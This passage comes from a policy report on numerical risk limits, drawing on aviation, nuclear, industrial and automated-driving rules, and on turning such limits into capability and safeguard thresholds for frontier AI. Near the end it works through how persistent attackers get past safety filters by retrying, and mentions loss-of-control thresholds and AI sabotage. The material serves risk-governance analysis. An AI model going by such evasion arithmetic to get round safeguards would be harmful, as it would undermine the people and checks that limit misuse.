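1/5,000 × 1/2 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

The flood now accounts for most of the risk, although the generators are as reliable as before. The FAA therefore warns manufacturers that systems may not be independent in practice, and recommends studying what could disable several at once, such as fire, leaking fluid or a shared design error.

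Even a detailed analysis may leave some sources of risk to be studied later. EDF Energy compared the calculated risks of the UK EPR, a reactor design for Britain, with the regulator's numerical targets and listed further work on releases that its analysis did not yet cover.

### F–N curves: limits on accidents that kill many people

The same individual risk could come from frequent small accidents or from one rare disaster, and an F–N curve separates these cases. F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph with the formula

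F(N) ≤ C / N^a.

The constant C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a = 1, and 100 times rarer if a = 2. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line that slopes down more steeply as a increases.

In its 2001 document, the HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. This limit gives one point for such a line. A line through that point has C = 50/5,000 = 0.01 if a = 1, and C = 50²/5,000 = 0.5 if a = 2.

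| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency if a = 1 | Highest frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 200 years |
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 2 million years |

The choice of exponent is mainly ethical. People who favour a = 1 argue that each victim's life counts equally, however many others die on the same day. A higher exponent can also draw money away from preventing small accidents that together kill more people. People who favour a = 2 reply that a very large disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves, because it can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and undermine trust in public institutions. British analysts have usually used an exponent of 1, while the Netherlands has used 2 for hazardous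 plants.

An F–N limit can reject a plant that would kill fewer people on average than one it accepts. Suppose one plant's only possible accident kills 100 people once in 8,000 years. It fails the limit with a = 1, which allows such accidents only once in 10,000 years. A second plant could pass with accidents that kill exactly 10, 100 and 1,000 people at yearly frequencies of 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.00001. It would kill an average of 0.028 people a year, compared with 0.0125 at the first plant. The HSE concedes that the method has drawbacks but considers it helpful "if used sensibly".

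The HSE based its criterion on a political decision about Canvey Island, a community on the Thames surrounded by oil, gas and chemical installations. Parliament discussed studies of the danger there, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The HSE limits the criterion to major industrial sites and similar activities, and warns that it may not suit the risks of dam bursts or stadium crushes.

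The HSE's death threshold is nearly the same as the one in California's SB 53, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, though this may well be a coincidence. Unlike SB 53, the HSE also limits the probability of such an accident, but its limit applies to each site separately. If 500 sites each just met it, Britain could expect one such disaster every ten years on average.

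The criterion also has less legal force than its wording suggests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns the British rules on major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are a concern only because many people might die in a single accident. HSE encourages operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

The draft from the ONR, the nuclear regulator, sets an upper boundary of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. This is ten times stricter than the HSE's line with a = 1. The death count includes people far away who die of cancer years later.

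### Automated driving: one death in ten million hours

The EU already has a numerical benchmark for software that drives a vehicle without human supervision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, travel a fixed route or park themselves. It is binding and applies directly in every member state.

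Under the regulation, a vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it may not be more dangerous overall than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A note in the technical annex, as adopted in 2022, suggests 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and lorries. This figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the vehicle is still no more dangerous overall than a manually driven one.

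If a company runs 1,500 driverless vehicles for ten hours a day, they operate for about 5.5 million hours a year. At 10^-7 deaths per hour, the fleet would cause roughly one death every two years.

The company could not wait for those deaths to find out whether it met the criterion. Even if nobody died, it would need about 30 million hours of driving, or five and a half years with the whole fleet, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10^-7. The regulation therefore requires several kinds of evidence before approval:

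- The manufacturer describes where and when the system can drive, sets acceptance criteria, and documents its safety management.
- It tests the system in ordinary traffic, in rare and dangerous situations, and with failed components. It can use simulations if it shows that they are reliable.
- A national approval authority or its technical service assesses the evidence and the vehicle's performance.
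- After approval, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles in use and reports safety data to the authority.

The authority can refuse approval in advance, which the AI Office cannot do for a general-purpose model. The EU also introduced driverless vehicles cautiously, with a maximum of 1,500 vehicles in a series, according to *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), slides from DG GROW, the Commission's industry department.

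A comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers and which roads the manufacturer chooses. In comments on a draft, the European Transport Safety Council, an independent safety organisation, warned that old national averages for different kinds of vehicle would be a poor baseline for a car that parks itself. The council wanted manufacturers to use recent data for the same area and service, and to improve on the current accident rate, not just match it. Its objection seems sound, especially for parking, because driving slowly in a car park should kill far fewer people per hour than driving on open roads.

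### What made these limits workable

Engineers can apply numerical limits to aircraft and reactors partly because these systems have limited uses. A generator has to supply electricity, and its failure can lead to harm in a limited number of ways. The makers of an automated shuttle likewise specify the roads and weather it can drive in. Engineers also have failure data for many components, such as pumps and valves, from thousands of hours of use. Designs stay fairly stable, so experience with one aircraft remains relevant to the next. A manufacturer that modifies an aircraft has to check whether the old safety assessment still applies.

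General-purpose AI models currently meet these conditions poorly because they have many uses, frequent new versions and little data on severe accidents. Automated driving is an intermediate case. Its software can be hard to interpret, but it performs one task in a defined setting, and its safety can be compared with that of human drivers.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements for the worst events. Aviation, for example, doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, which gives some protection if the estimates are wrong. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs the same combination, but that the opacity of current models makes it difficult to guarantee that they meet such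 requirements.

### How accurate nuclear risk estimates have been

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975, gave the best-known early estimate of the probability of a core melt, about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 an expert review concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, though the reviewers could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

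By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years. At one in 20,000, that implies

14,500 ÷ 20,000 = 0.7 core melts.

There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which destroyed five reactor cores in total. The observed rate was one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years, which is four times the estimated rate, or seven times if we count cores instead of accidents. If the estimate had been right for all reactors, and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

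This comparison is somewhat unfair because the study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with very different weaknesses. American power reactors have had one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was roughly one in five, so the American record is compatible with the estimate. The worldwide record is stronger evidence against applying a figure from well-studied plants to reactors in general.

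The accidents also show where estimates tend to go wrong. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the grid and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so safeguards that were meant to be independent failed together. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency cooling. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so its analysis was useful for finding weaknesses even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable.

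Individual components can also perform worse than calculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, reported that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in use than calculated in risk assessments. The group also compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same Westinghouse design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was 13 times more likely to have an accident, but a recalculation reduced this to twice as likely. An error of that size could move a plant from one side of a limit to the other.

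Aviation has had such failures too. Boeing did not rate unintended activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

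Designers of newer reactors often estimate the chance of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year. If 400 reactors met that figure, core damage would occur once every 2,500 years on average. Decades without an accident would therefore not confirm the estimate, though a few accidents in that time would show that it was badly wrong.

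## Choosing a limit for AI: which harms, whose risk and how much

Aircraft regulators can limit the probability of a crash per hour of flight, but AI has no such obvious event or unit. To add a probability limit to SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice, legislators would first have to decide which harms count, whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry, and whether it covers all risk or only the risk that AI adds. These decisions can affect how strict the limit is as much as the number itself does.

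### Which harms to count

Deaths are the usual starting point because they are serious and fairly easy to count. The American laws cover only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which leaves out harm that affects people one at a time. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and each year it contributes to the suicide of one user in 10 million. That would be 50 deaths a year, all in separate incidents. Tanit Koch, writing in The New World, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has cited transcripts in which an AI system had information showing that a child was suicidal and offered companionship instead of recommending a therapist. A limit on total yearly deaths would cover such cases, unlike a limit on large accidents.

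A regulator must also decide how direct the link between model and harm has to be. Koessler and colleagues would count a harm only if it would not have happened without the model. They suggest that a limit could also be restricted to first-order effects. Such a limit would cover an attack by criminals who used the model, but not the hardship of workers the model displaced.

Numerical limits are harder to apply to harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Suppose a recruitment tool screens two million applicants a year and wrongly rejects 20,000 because of their sex or race. An auditor can measure such a frequent harm directly, without having to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. But anti-discrimination law protects each applicant, and few people would accept an employer's defence that it had stayed within its yearly allowance. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers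 have proposed thresholds for discrimination, deception and socio-economic harm, while others doubt that risk management can express such harms properly. For violations of rights, a ban, with measurement to check compliance, seems more suitable than a limit that allows some of them.

A single limit for all harms would also need an exchange rate between them, such as how many leaked medical records are as bad as one death. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred separate limits for different harms. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), separate limits scored 1.22 on average, and a single limit for unacceptable risk scored −0.67. Russell similarly told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence".

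Separate limits have to be stricter than a combined one, because each covers only part of the total. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Koessler and colleagues point out that the total is about the same. If an AI regulator took a limit meant for a whole industry and applied it separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, it would allow four times the risk.

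### Per use, per model or for the whole industry

Aviation limits risk per flight-hour, so the number of accidents allowed rises with the amount of flying. The equivalent for AI would be a limit per conversation. If a model holds a billion conversations a day and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a disaster, the result is

365 billion × 1/1 trillion = 0.365 disasters a year, or about one every three years.

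An annual limit avoids this problem because it stays the same however popular the model becomes. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A regulator could deal with this by counting the harm that a year's activity causes, whenever it occurs. The geographical scope is simpler because a frontier model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world, whereas American nuclear goals consider people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for wider risk.

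A yearly limit can still be ambiguous about whose risk it covers. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. They would eventually express it as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. Until the severity of all harms can be quantified, they would accept a probability attached to a described scenario. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If this applied to each of 24 models separately, and the models' risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year could reach

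1 − 0.9^24 = 92%.

The example also leaves open how bad the damage is. A brief local power cut and a month-long national blackout would both count.

To see how a regulator might divide a limit for the whole industry, take the British figure for a single hazardous site, one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that society allows the whole frontier AI industry the same risk, and that the industry consists of eight developers with three models each. If all 24 models get equal shares, each may have a risk of

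1/5,000 ÷ 24 = 1/120,000 a year.

Equal shares per model would reward a company for releasing more models. The regulator could instead give each developer one in 40,000. A developer with a single model could use the whole amount on it, while one with ten models would have to average one in 400,000 per model. Shares could also follow usage, on the grounds that a widely used model brings more benefit. A company with half of all usage would get one in 10,000, and a newcomer with 1% would get one in 500,000. This rule would favour established companies and might stop a newcomer from releasing anything.

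If the regulator let every model reach the full limit of one in 5,000, the industry could cause such a disaster about once in 208 years. If the number of models doubled to 48, each model's share would have to fall to one in 240,000, or the total risk would double. A regulator could hold back part of the allowance for new entrants, or let companies trade their shares. Trading would encourage safeguards where they are cheapest, but it would also let the richest company buy the right to impose the most risk.

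*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, divides risk further, using a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute.

### Absolute or marginal risk

People made biological weapons and attacked hospitals' computers before language models existed. An absolute limit on such attacks would cover those made without AI too, and if the world already exceeded the limit, no company could release even a harmless model. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase that AI causes, where AI makes an existing danger worse. They would state the increase as an absolute amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

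The case for judging a new model by its marginal risk is strongest when the model gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Withholding it would then protect nobody and deprive legitimate users of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anybody can download. Such a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a comparison made at release may not stay valid, because users can later retrain the model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

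The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or competitors' models. A similar principle in European transport regulation, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works reasonably well when a new train replaces an old one, but a new AI model often adds to the models already available, especially if people have downloaded the old ones and can keep using them.

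Suppose that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% without AI. A regulator allows each new model to raise the existing risk by a tenth, and counts earlier models as part of the baseline. After 24 releases, the yearly chance could be

1% × 1.1^24 = 9.8%.

Every release would have complied. If the regulator had instead fixed the baseline at 1% and applied the same allowance to all models together, the chance could not have exceeded 1.1%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal from Berkeley, warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. It recommends setting capability thresholds using studies that compare what people can do with and without AI help. It says that comparing a new model with other available models can be informative, but that making open-weight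 releases depend on comparisons with the company's previous open release is bad policy.

A baseline of competitors' models can make every model's marginal risk look close to zero, as in the hospital example. The test of whether the harm would have happened without the model has the same flaw. If eight companies sell models that are equally helpful to an attacker, and together the models raise the chance of an attack by one percentage point a year, all eight pass the test. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to measure marginal risk against competitors when justifying a deployment. A company that held back alone would lose business without making anyone safer, which is a good argument for a common rule but a weak one for letting each company measure its risk against the others'.

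*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's method, avoids the shifting baseline by estimating the risk in a world where nobody uses language models. The estimate relies heavily on historical frequencies and incident reports. It will become harder to update as AI spreads, because nobody will still be able to observe such a world. Loss of control has no such baseline, so all of its risk counts as marginal risk.

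The most defensible of these options seems to be a cap on the total risk that all frontier models add, compared with a world without them. It doesn't count older dangers against developers, and it keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. The regulator would still have to decide whether to subtract the attacks that AI prevents, for example by finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

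### How high to set the limit

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have chosen acceptable levels of risk by looking at risks that people already take, such as driving, by copying the limits of other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts mildly supported copying other industries, cost–benefit analysis and relying on expert opinion, with averages of about 0.6 for each, and were neutral about using the risks of everyday life. Drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what risk they would accept from somebody else's AI model.

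Most regulators appear to have copied other regulators' limits, and many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. That limit is suitable for people living near a factory, but if AI exposed all 8.2 billion people to that risk, the limit would allow an average of 8,200 deaths a year. It would also allow a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies. AI therefore needs a limit on large disasters as well as one that protects individuals.

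Existing limits on large disasters vary widely, so a regulator who wants to copy another industry's limit still has to choose which industry. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million, in British criteria for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels. A risk of one in 10 million would be acceptable under the British criteria but 100 times too high for even the upper Swiss limit.

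Extending a limit to larger disasters also involves a choice about how quickly the allowed probability should fall. On the F–N formula C/N^a, the illustrative limit has C = 0.01 with an exponent of 1 and C = 0.5 with an exponent of 2. For one million deaths, the limits are

0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10^-8 a year, and

0.5 ÷ 1,000,000² = 5 × 10^-13 a year.

| Who the limit applies to | 50 or more deaths | One million or more deaths, exponent 1 | One million or more deaths, exponent 2 |
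|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| Each of 8 developers | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 16 trillion |
| Each of 24 models | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 48 trillion |

Dividing the limit among 24 models makes each model's limit 24 times stricter for disasters of any size. Raising the exponent from 1 to 2 has no effect on the limit for a disaster that kills 50 people, but makes it 20,000 times stricter for one that kills a million. How the limit is shared therefore matters more than the exponent for smaller disasters, but less for the largest.

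The formula that Campos and colleagues prefer, probability multiplied by severity, implicitly sets the exponent to 1. If a scenario may cause at most 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01 expected deaths, a scenario with a million deaths may have a probability of at most 10^-8. Dutch nuclear regulators use an exponent of 2, with limits of one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and one in a billion a year for 1,000.

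These extrapolations take the criterion far beyond the industrial sites British regulators meant it for. No evidence about a model could distinguish a probability of one in 48 trillion from one a thousand times higher, so a limit that low would in practice ban any model with a plausible path to a million deaths.

### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets the level has to settle three trade-offs. The first is between harms and benefits. To settle it, shipping regulators took the ratio of deaths to revenue in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships. They used revenue as a measure of an industry's benefit to society. Suppose that aviation earned $2 billion for every death. An AI industry with annual revenue of $400 billion would then be allowed 200 deaths a year. However, revenue is a poor measure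 of AI's benefits, because it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances and it includes money from products that do their users no good.

Caution could mean giving up large benefits. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, reconstructs a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person worries about a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts its probability at about 5% and finds this acceptable because they think the risk of inaction is at least as high.

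The person who accepts 5% may have a reasonable case. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and a year's delay for safety work would cut the chance of the million-death disaster from 5% to 1%. The delay would save 40,000 lives on average but lose 100,000. An F–N limit would still forbid the release, since even 1% is far above one in 100 million. People who favour the limit can answer that the forecast of 100,000 lives comes from those who want to sell the model, and that patients would still get most of the benefits after a delay. But they can't claim that delay is harmless. Koessler and colleagues would take benefits into account when setting the limit, even if companies can't later use them as a reason to exceed it.

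The second trade-off is between reducing risk and the cost of safeguards. A regulator can set a looser limit where reducing risk is expensive, or combine a fixed ceiling with ALARP, so that cost is considered only when risk is below the ceiling. Most experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported the second approach. For AI, the trade-off also includes the work that safeguards prevent, since a model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses also refuses people developing vaccines.

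Finally, a regulator has to decide whether it is worse to approve a dangerous model or to block a safe one. Suppose risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. To be sure that the true risk is below one in 10,000, the regulator must require an estimate below one in 100,000. It will then also reject a model whose risk is accurately estimated at one in 50,000, even though that is below one in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. But the margin should be explicit. If a regulator uses a high exponent, analysts make a pessimistic assumption at every step, and the regulator then demands another tenfold margin, the result may be stricter than anyone intended.

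### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed one of the few specific risk limits for AI. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he put the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million a year. From this he derived a limit on the chance of extinction of between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

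His figures vary. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him as saying that the industry is off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. In Koch's account, the accepted risk of a meltdown is one in a million, ten times higher than in the interview. The American benchmark for core damage, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, is far less strict than either. Russell also compares a yearly limit with chief executives' estimates, such as 10% or 25%, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at some point.

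The argument still holds after most of these corrections. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, which is 500,000 times his limit of one in 100 million. Making the American benchmark ten times stricter for extinction gives a limit of one in 100,000, and 0.5% is still 500 times that. The argument depends much more on whether the estimates of catastrophe are even roughly right than on these corrections. Sarah Erfani, a University of Melbourne professor on the same panel in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she wanted more work on reducing the risks.

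Russell makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which is surprisingly lenient because extinction would kill vastly more people than any nuclear accident has. The illustrative F–N line with an exponent of 1 would allow the death of all 8.2 billion people only about once in 820 billion years. In Koch's account, the justification for one in 100 million is instead that it is similar to the risk from an asteroid. A limit based on natural dangers is easier to defend than one in 820 billion, because it requires developers not to add noticeably to a risk humanity already faces.

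### Extinction as a special case

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, shows why even a small change in the probability of extinction can outweigh almost anything else. If mathematicians could lower it by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Those who also value future generations would count many more, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake or pay compensation. These are reasons for an exponent above 1, or for a separate limit on extinction risk.

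Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it becomes tolerable. The severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability, and the article argues that probability should count for more. It gives the example of Manhattan Project scientists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later.

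The objection is correct that describing a frightening scenario is not evidence that it will happen. Someone who multiplies eight billion deaths by an invented probability can justify almost any policy. But the example also supports putting the burden of proof on developers, because the scientists tested the bomb only after they could show that the atmosphere wouldn't burn. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* quotes Russell asking for a similar barrier, which a developer may cross only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. The main difference is that the physicists had a theory that could settle the question and AI developers currently do not, so a strict burden of proof might block advanced models for a long time, whether or not they are dangerous.

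### The consent of those exposed

People accept higher risks when they choose them or are paid to take them, which is partly why British limits are looser for workers. Most of the people a frontier model could harm have not agreed to the risk and are not paid by the developer to take it, and many have never used the model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a departing Anthropic safety researcher accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Similarly, Russell told AP that building superintelligence is comparable to playing Russian roulette.

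Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since one person could veto any power station or airline. Democracies usually let elected governments accept risks on the public's behalf. This is less satisfactory for AI because the harm can cross borders. If the United States allows its companies a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a global catastrophe, about 96% of the people exposed live in other countries and cannot vote on the decision. They could also lose access to medical discoveries, again without a vote, if the United States set the limit too strictly. International agreement on a limit would be best in principle, but the summit commitment to develop shared thresholds has not yet produced one.

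The distribution of risk also matters because the people exposed have not consented to it. The industry could meet a limit on its total risk while most of that risk fell on patients in countries with poorly protected hospitals. Regulators in other industries have sometimes given such groups extra protection. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues.

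### Who may set the number

Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the limit, partly because companies profit from a loose one while other people bear most of the harm. Campos and colleagues agree, and want the process to be democratically legitimate. Until that happens, they would have each developer publish its own risk tolerance, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms. Developers are far from doing this. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

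On average, the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues opposed letting companies alone set the limit (−1.43) or having companies set it now and governments later (−1.03). They opposed leaving it to governments alone less strongly (−0.42). Their preferred option was a panel of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08). A panel could make it easier to challenge governments' own interests, such as staying ahead of rival countries. Some participants cautioned, however, that members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

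That concern applies more to some decisions than to others. People need no technical training to say whether one disaster with a million deaths is worse than a thousand disasters with a thousand deaths each, or how much risk they would accept for faster medical progress. Specialists are better placed to divide the limit among models and judge how large a margin the estimates need. A legislature could therefore set the total and the exponent after public consultation, and leave the rest to a regulator. The legislature would need to ask more specific questions than pollsters have so far. In a September 2026 poll reported by AP, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't show what probability of disaster they would accept.

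## Turning a risk limit into capability and safeguard triggers

Engineers training a model can't directly apply a limit such as one disaster in 40,000 years. They have no tool for measuring so small a probability, and they can't wait for disasters to reveal it. But they can find out within days how many hacking tasks the model solves, or how often testers get around its safeguards. For a limit to affect their work, somebody has to decide which of these results mean the risk is too high. Nuclear regulators took a similar step when they added a benchmark for core damage to their goals for limiting deaths.

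### Key risk and control indicators

In the method of Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a developer first promises not to exceed a risk tolerance. It then uses risk models to choose two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measure signs of danger. Key control indicators, such as the share of attackers that safeguards stop, measure how well the safeguards work.

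The developer then sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs. Whenever a model reaches a threshold on the risk indicator, its safeguards must reach the matching threshold on the control indicator. If they do not, the developer must pause development until they do.

The risk model links the risk tolerance to the capability and safeguard thresholds, so fixing any two of the three determines the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and the quality of its safeguards can work out the highest capability score it may allow. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks and a developer can mainly vary how capable its models are.

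In the paper's fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must protect the model against theft to a specified security level, so that the chance of $500 million in damage stays below 1% a year. The paper does not calculate the link between the 60% score and the 1% limit, and it acknowledges that such links are still difficult to make.

### A worked example: attacks on large companies

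Suppose a developer will tolerate one attack every 100 years that costs $500 million or more. It expects 100 criminal groups a year to try to use its model against large companies, and one in 100 successful attacks to cost that much. It still has to find out how much the model would help these groups.

Campos and colleagues suggest using a Delphi survey, in which specialists give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The specialists might say which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Scores on a test built from such tasks would correspond to estimated real-world risk, unlike scores on ordinary benchmarks.

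Suppose the specialists conclude that a model that solves 60% of the tasks would turn failure into success for one group in ten. Without safeguards, the developer could expect

100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.1 very costly attacks a year.

That is ten times the tolerance, so the safeguards have to stop nine out of ten groups. The same calculation gives the share they have to stop at other scores.

| Score on the hacking test | Groups that succeed only because of the model | Very costly attacks a year without safeguards | Groups that safeguards must stop |
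|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 200 | 0.005 | None |
| 40% | 1 in 50 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 80% | 1 in 4 | 0.25 | 96% |

If the tolerance were one attack in 1,000 years, the model that scores 60% would need safeguards that stop 99% of groups, and even the model that scores 20% would need safeguards that stop 80%.

The developer also has to measure the safeguards in the right way. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests will not stop 90% of groups, because a group can try again. If one answer is enough, and each of 20 attempts has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a group succeeds with a probability of

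1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

To stop nine in ten such groups, the filter would have to block about 99.5% of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close a suspicious account after the first few. Testers should therefore imitate a persistent attacker from start to finish instead of counting blocked requests.

Filters also don't help once someone has stolen the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that thieves publish the 60% model, and that every group can then use it freely. This adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 attacks a year, which is half the tolerance, so the filters would have to stop about 95% of groups instead of 90%. Campos and colleagues therefore want separate control indicators for theft protection and for safeguards on use.

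They add a third kind for models that could cause serious harm on their own, which requires the developer to have positive evidence that the model won't, for example from understanding its internal workings. In early 2025 they knew of no method that could give such strong guarantees. A developer might therefore reach the risk threshold for loss of control and have no way to meet the matching control threshold.

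The developer can do most of this work before the final training run by setting the tolerance, choosing the thresholds and using the planned computation to forecast which thresholds the model is likely to cross. During training, it repeats the tests and looks for hazards it had missed. It continues testing after release because new tools can make a model more capable. It should also monitor changes in the outside world. If the number of groups attempting such attacks doubled to 200, the safeguards on the 60% model would need to stop 95% of them.

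As in the hospital example, the result depends heavily on the estimate of how much the model helps. If that estimate is too low, the developer can exceed its risk limit while meeting every threshold it has set. SaferAI has since used detailed scenarios to try to estimate such quantities.

### What triggers action at five companies

AI companies already use similar pairs of triggers. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how, once a model reaches a capability threshold, its safeguards must meet a second threshold before the company can continue training the model or release it.

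The main difference from SaferAI's method is that none of the five companies compared here states a probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared 2025 versions of all five frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice.

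| Framework | What triggers action | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significant help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; AI in a trusted position that could carry out sabotage; automated research | Safeguards that the company plans for each threshold; risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
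| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels", including for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | A plan to reduce the risk, or suspension of deployment until the company has dealt with it |
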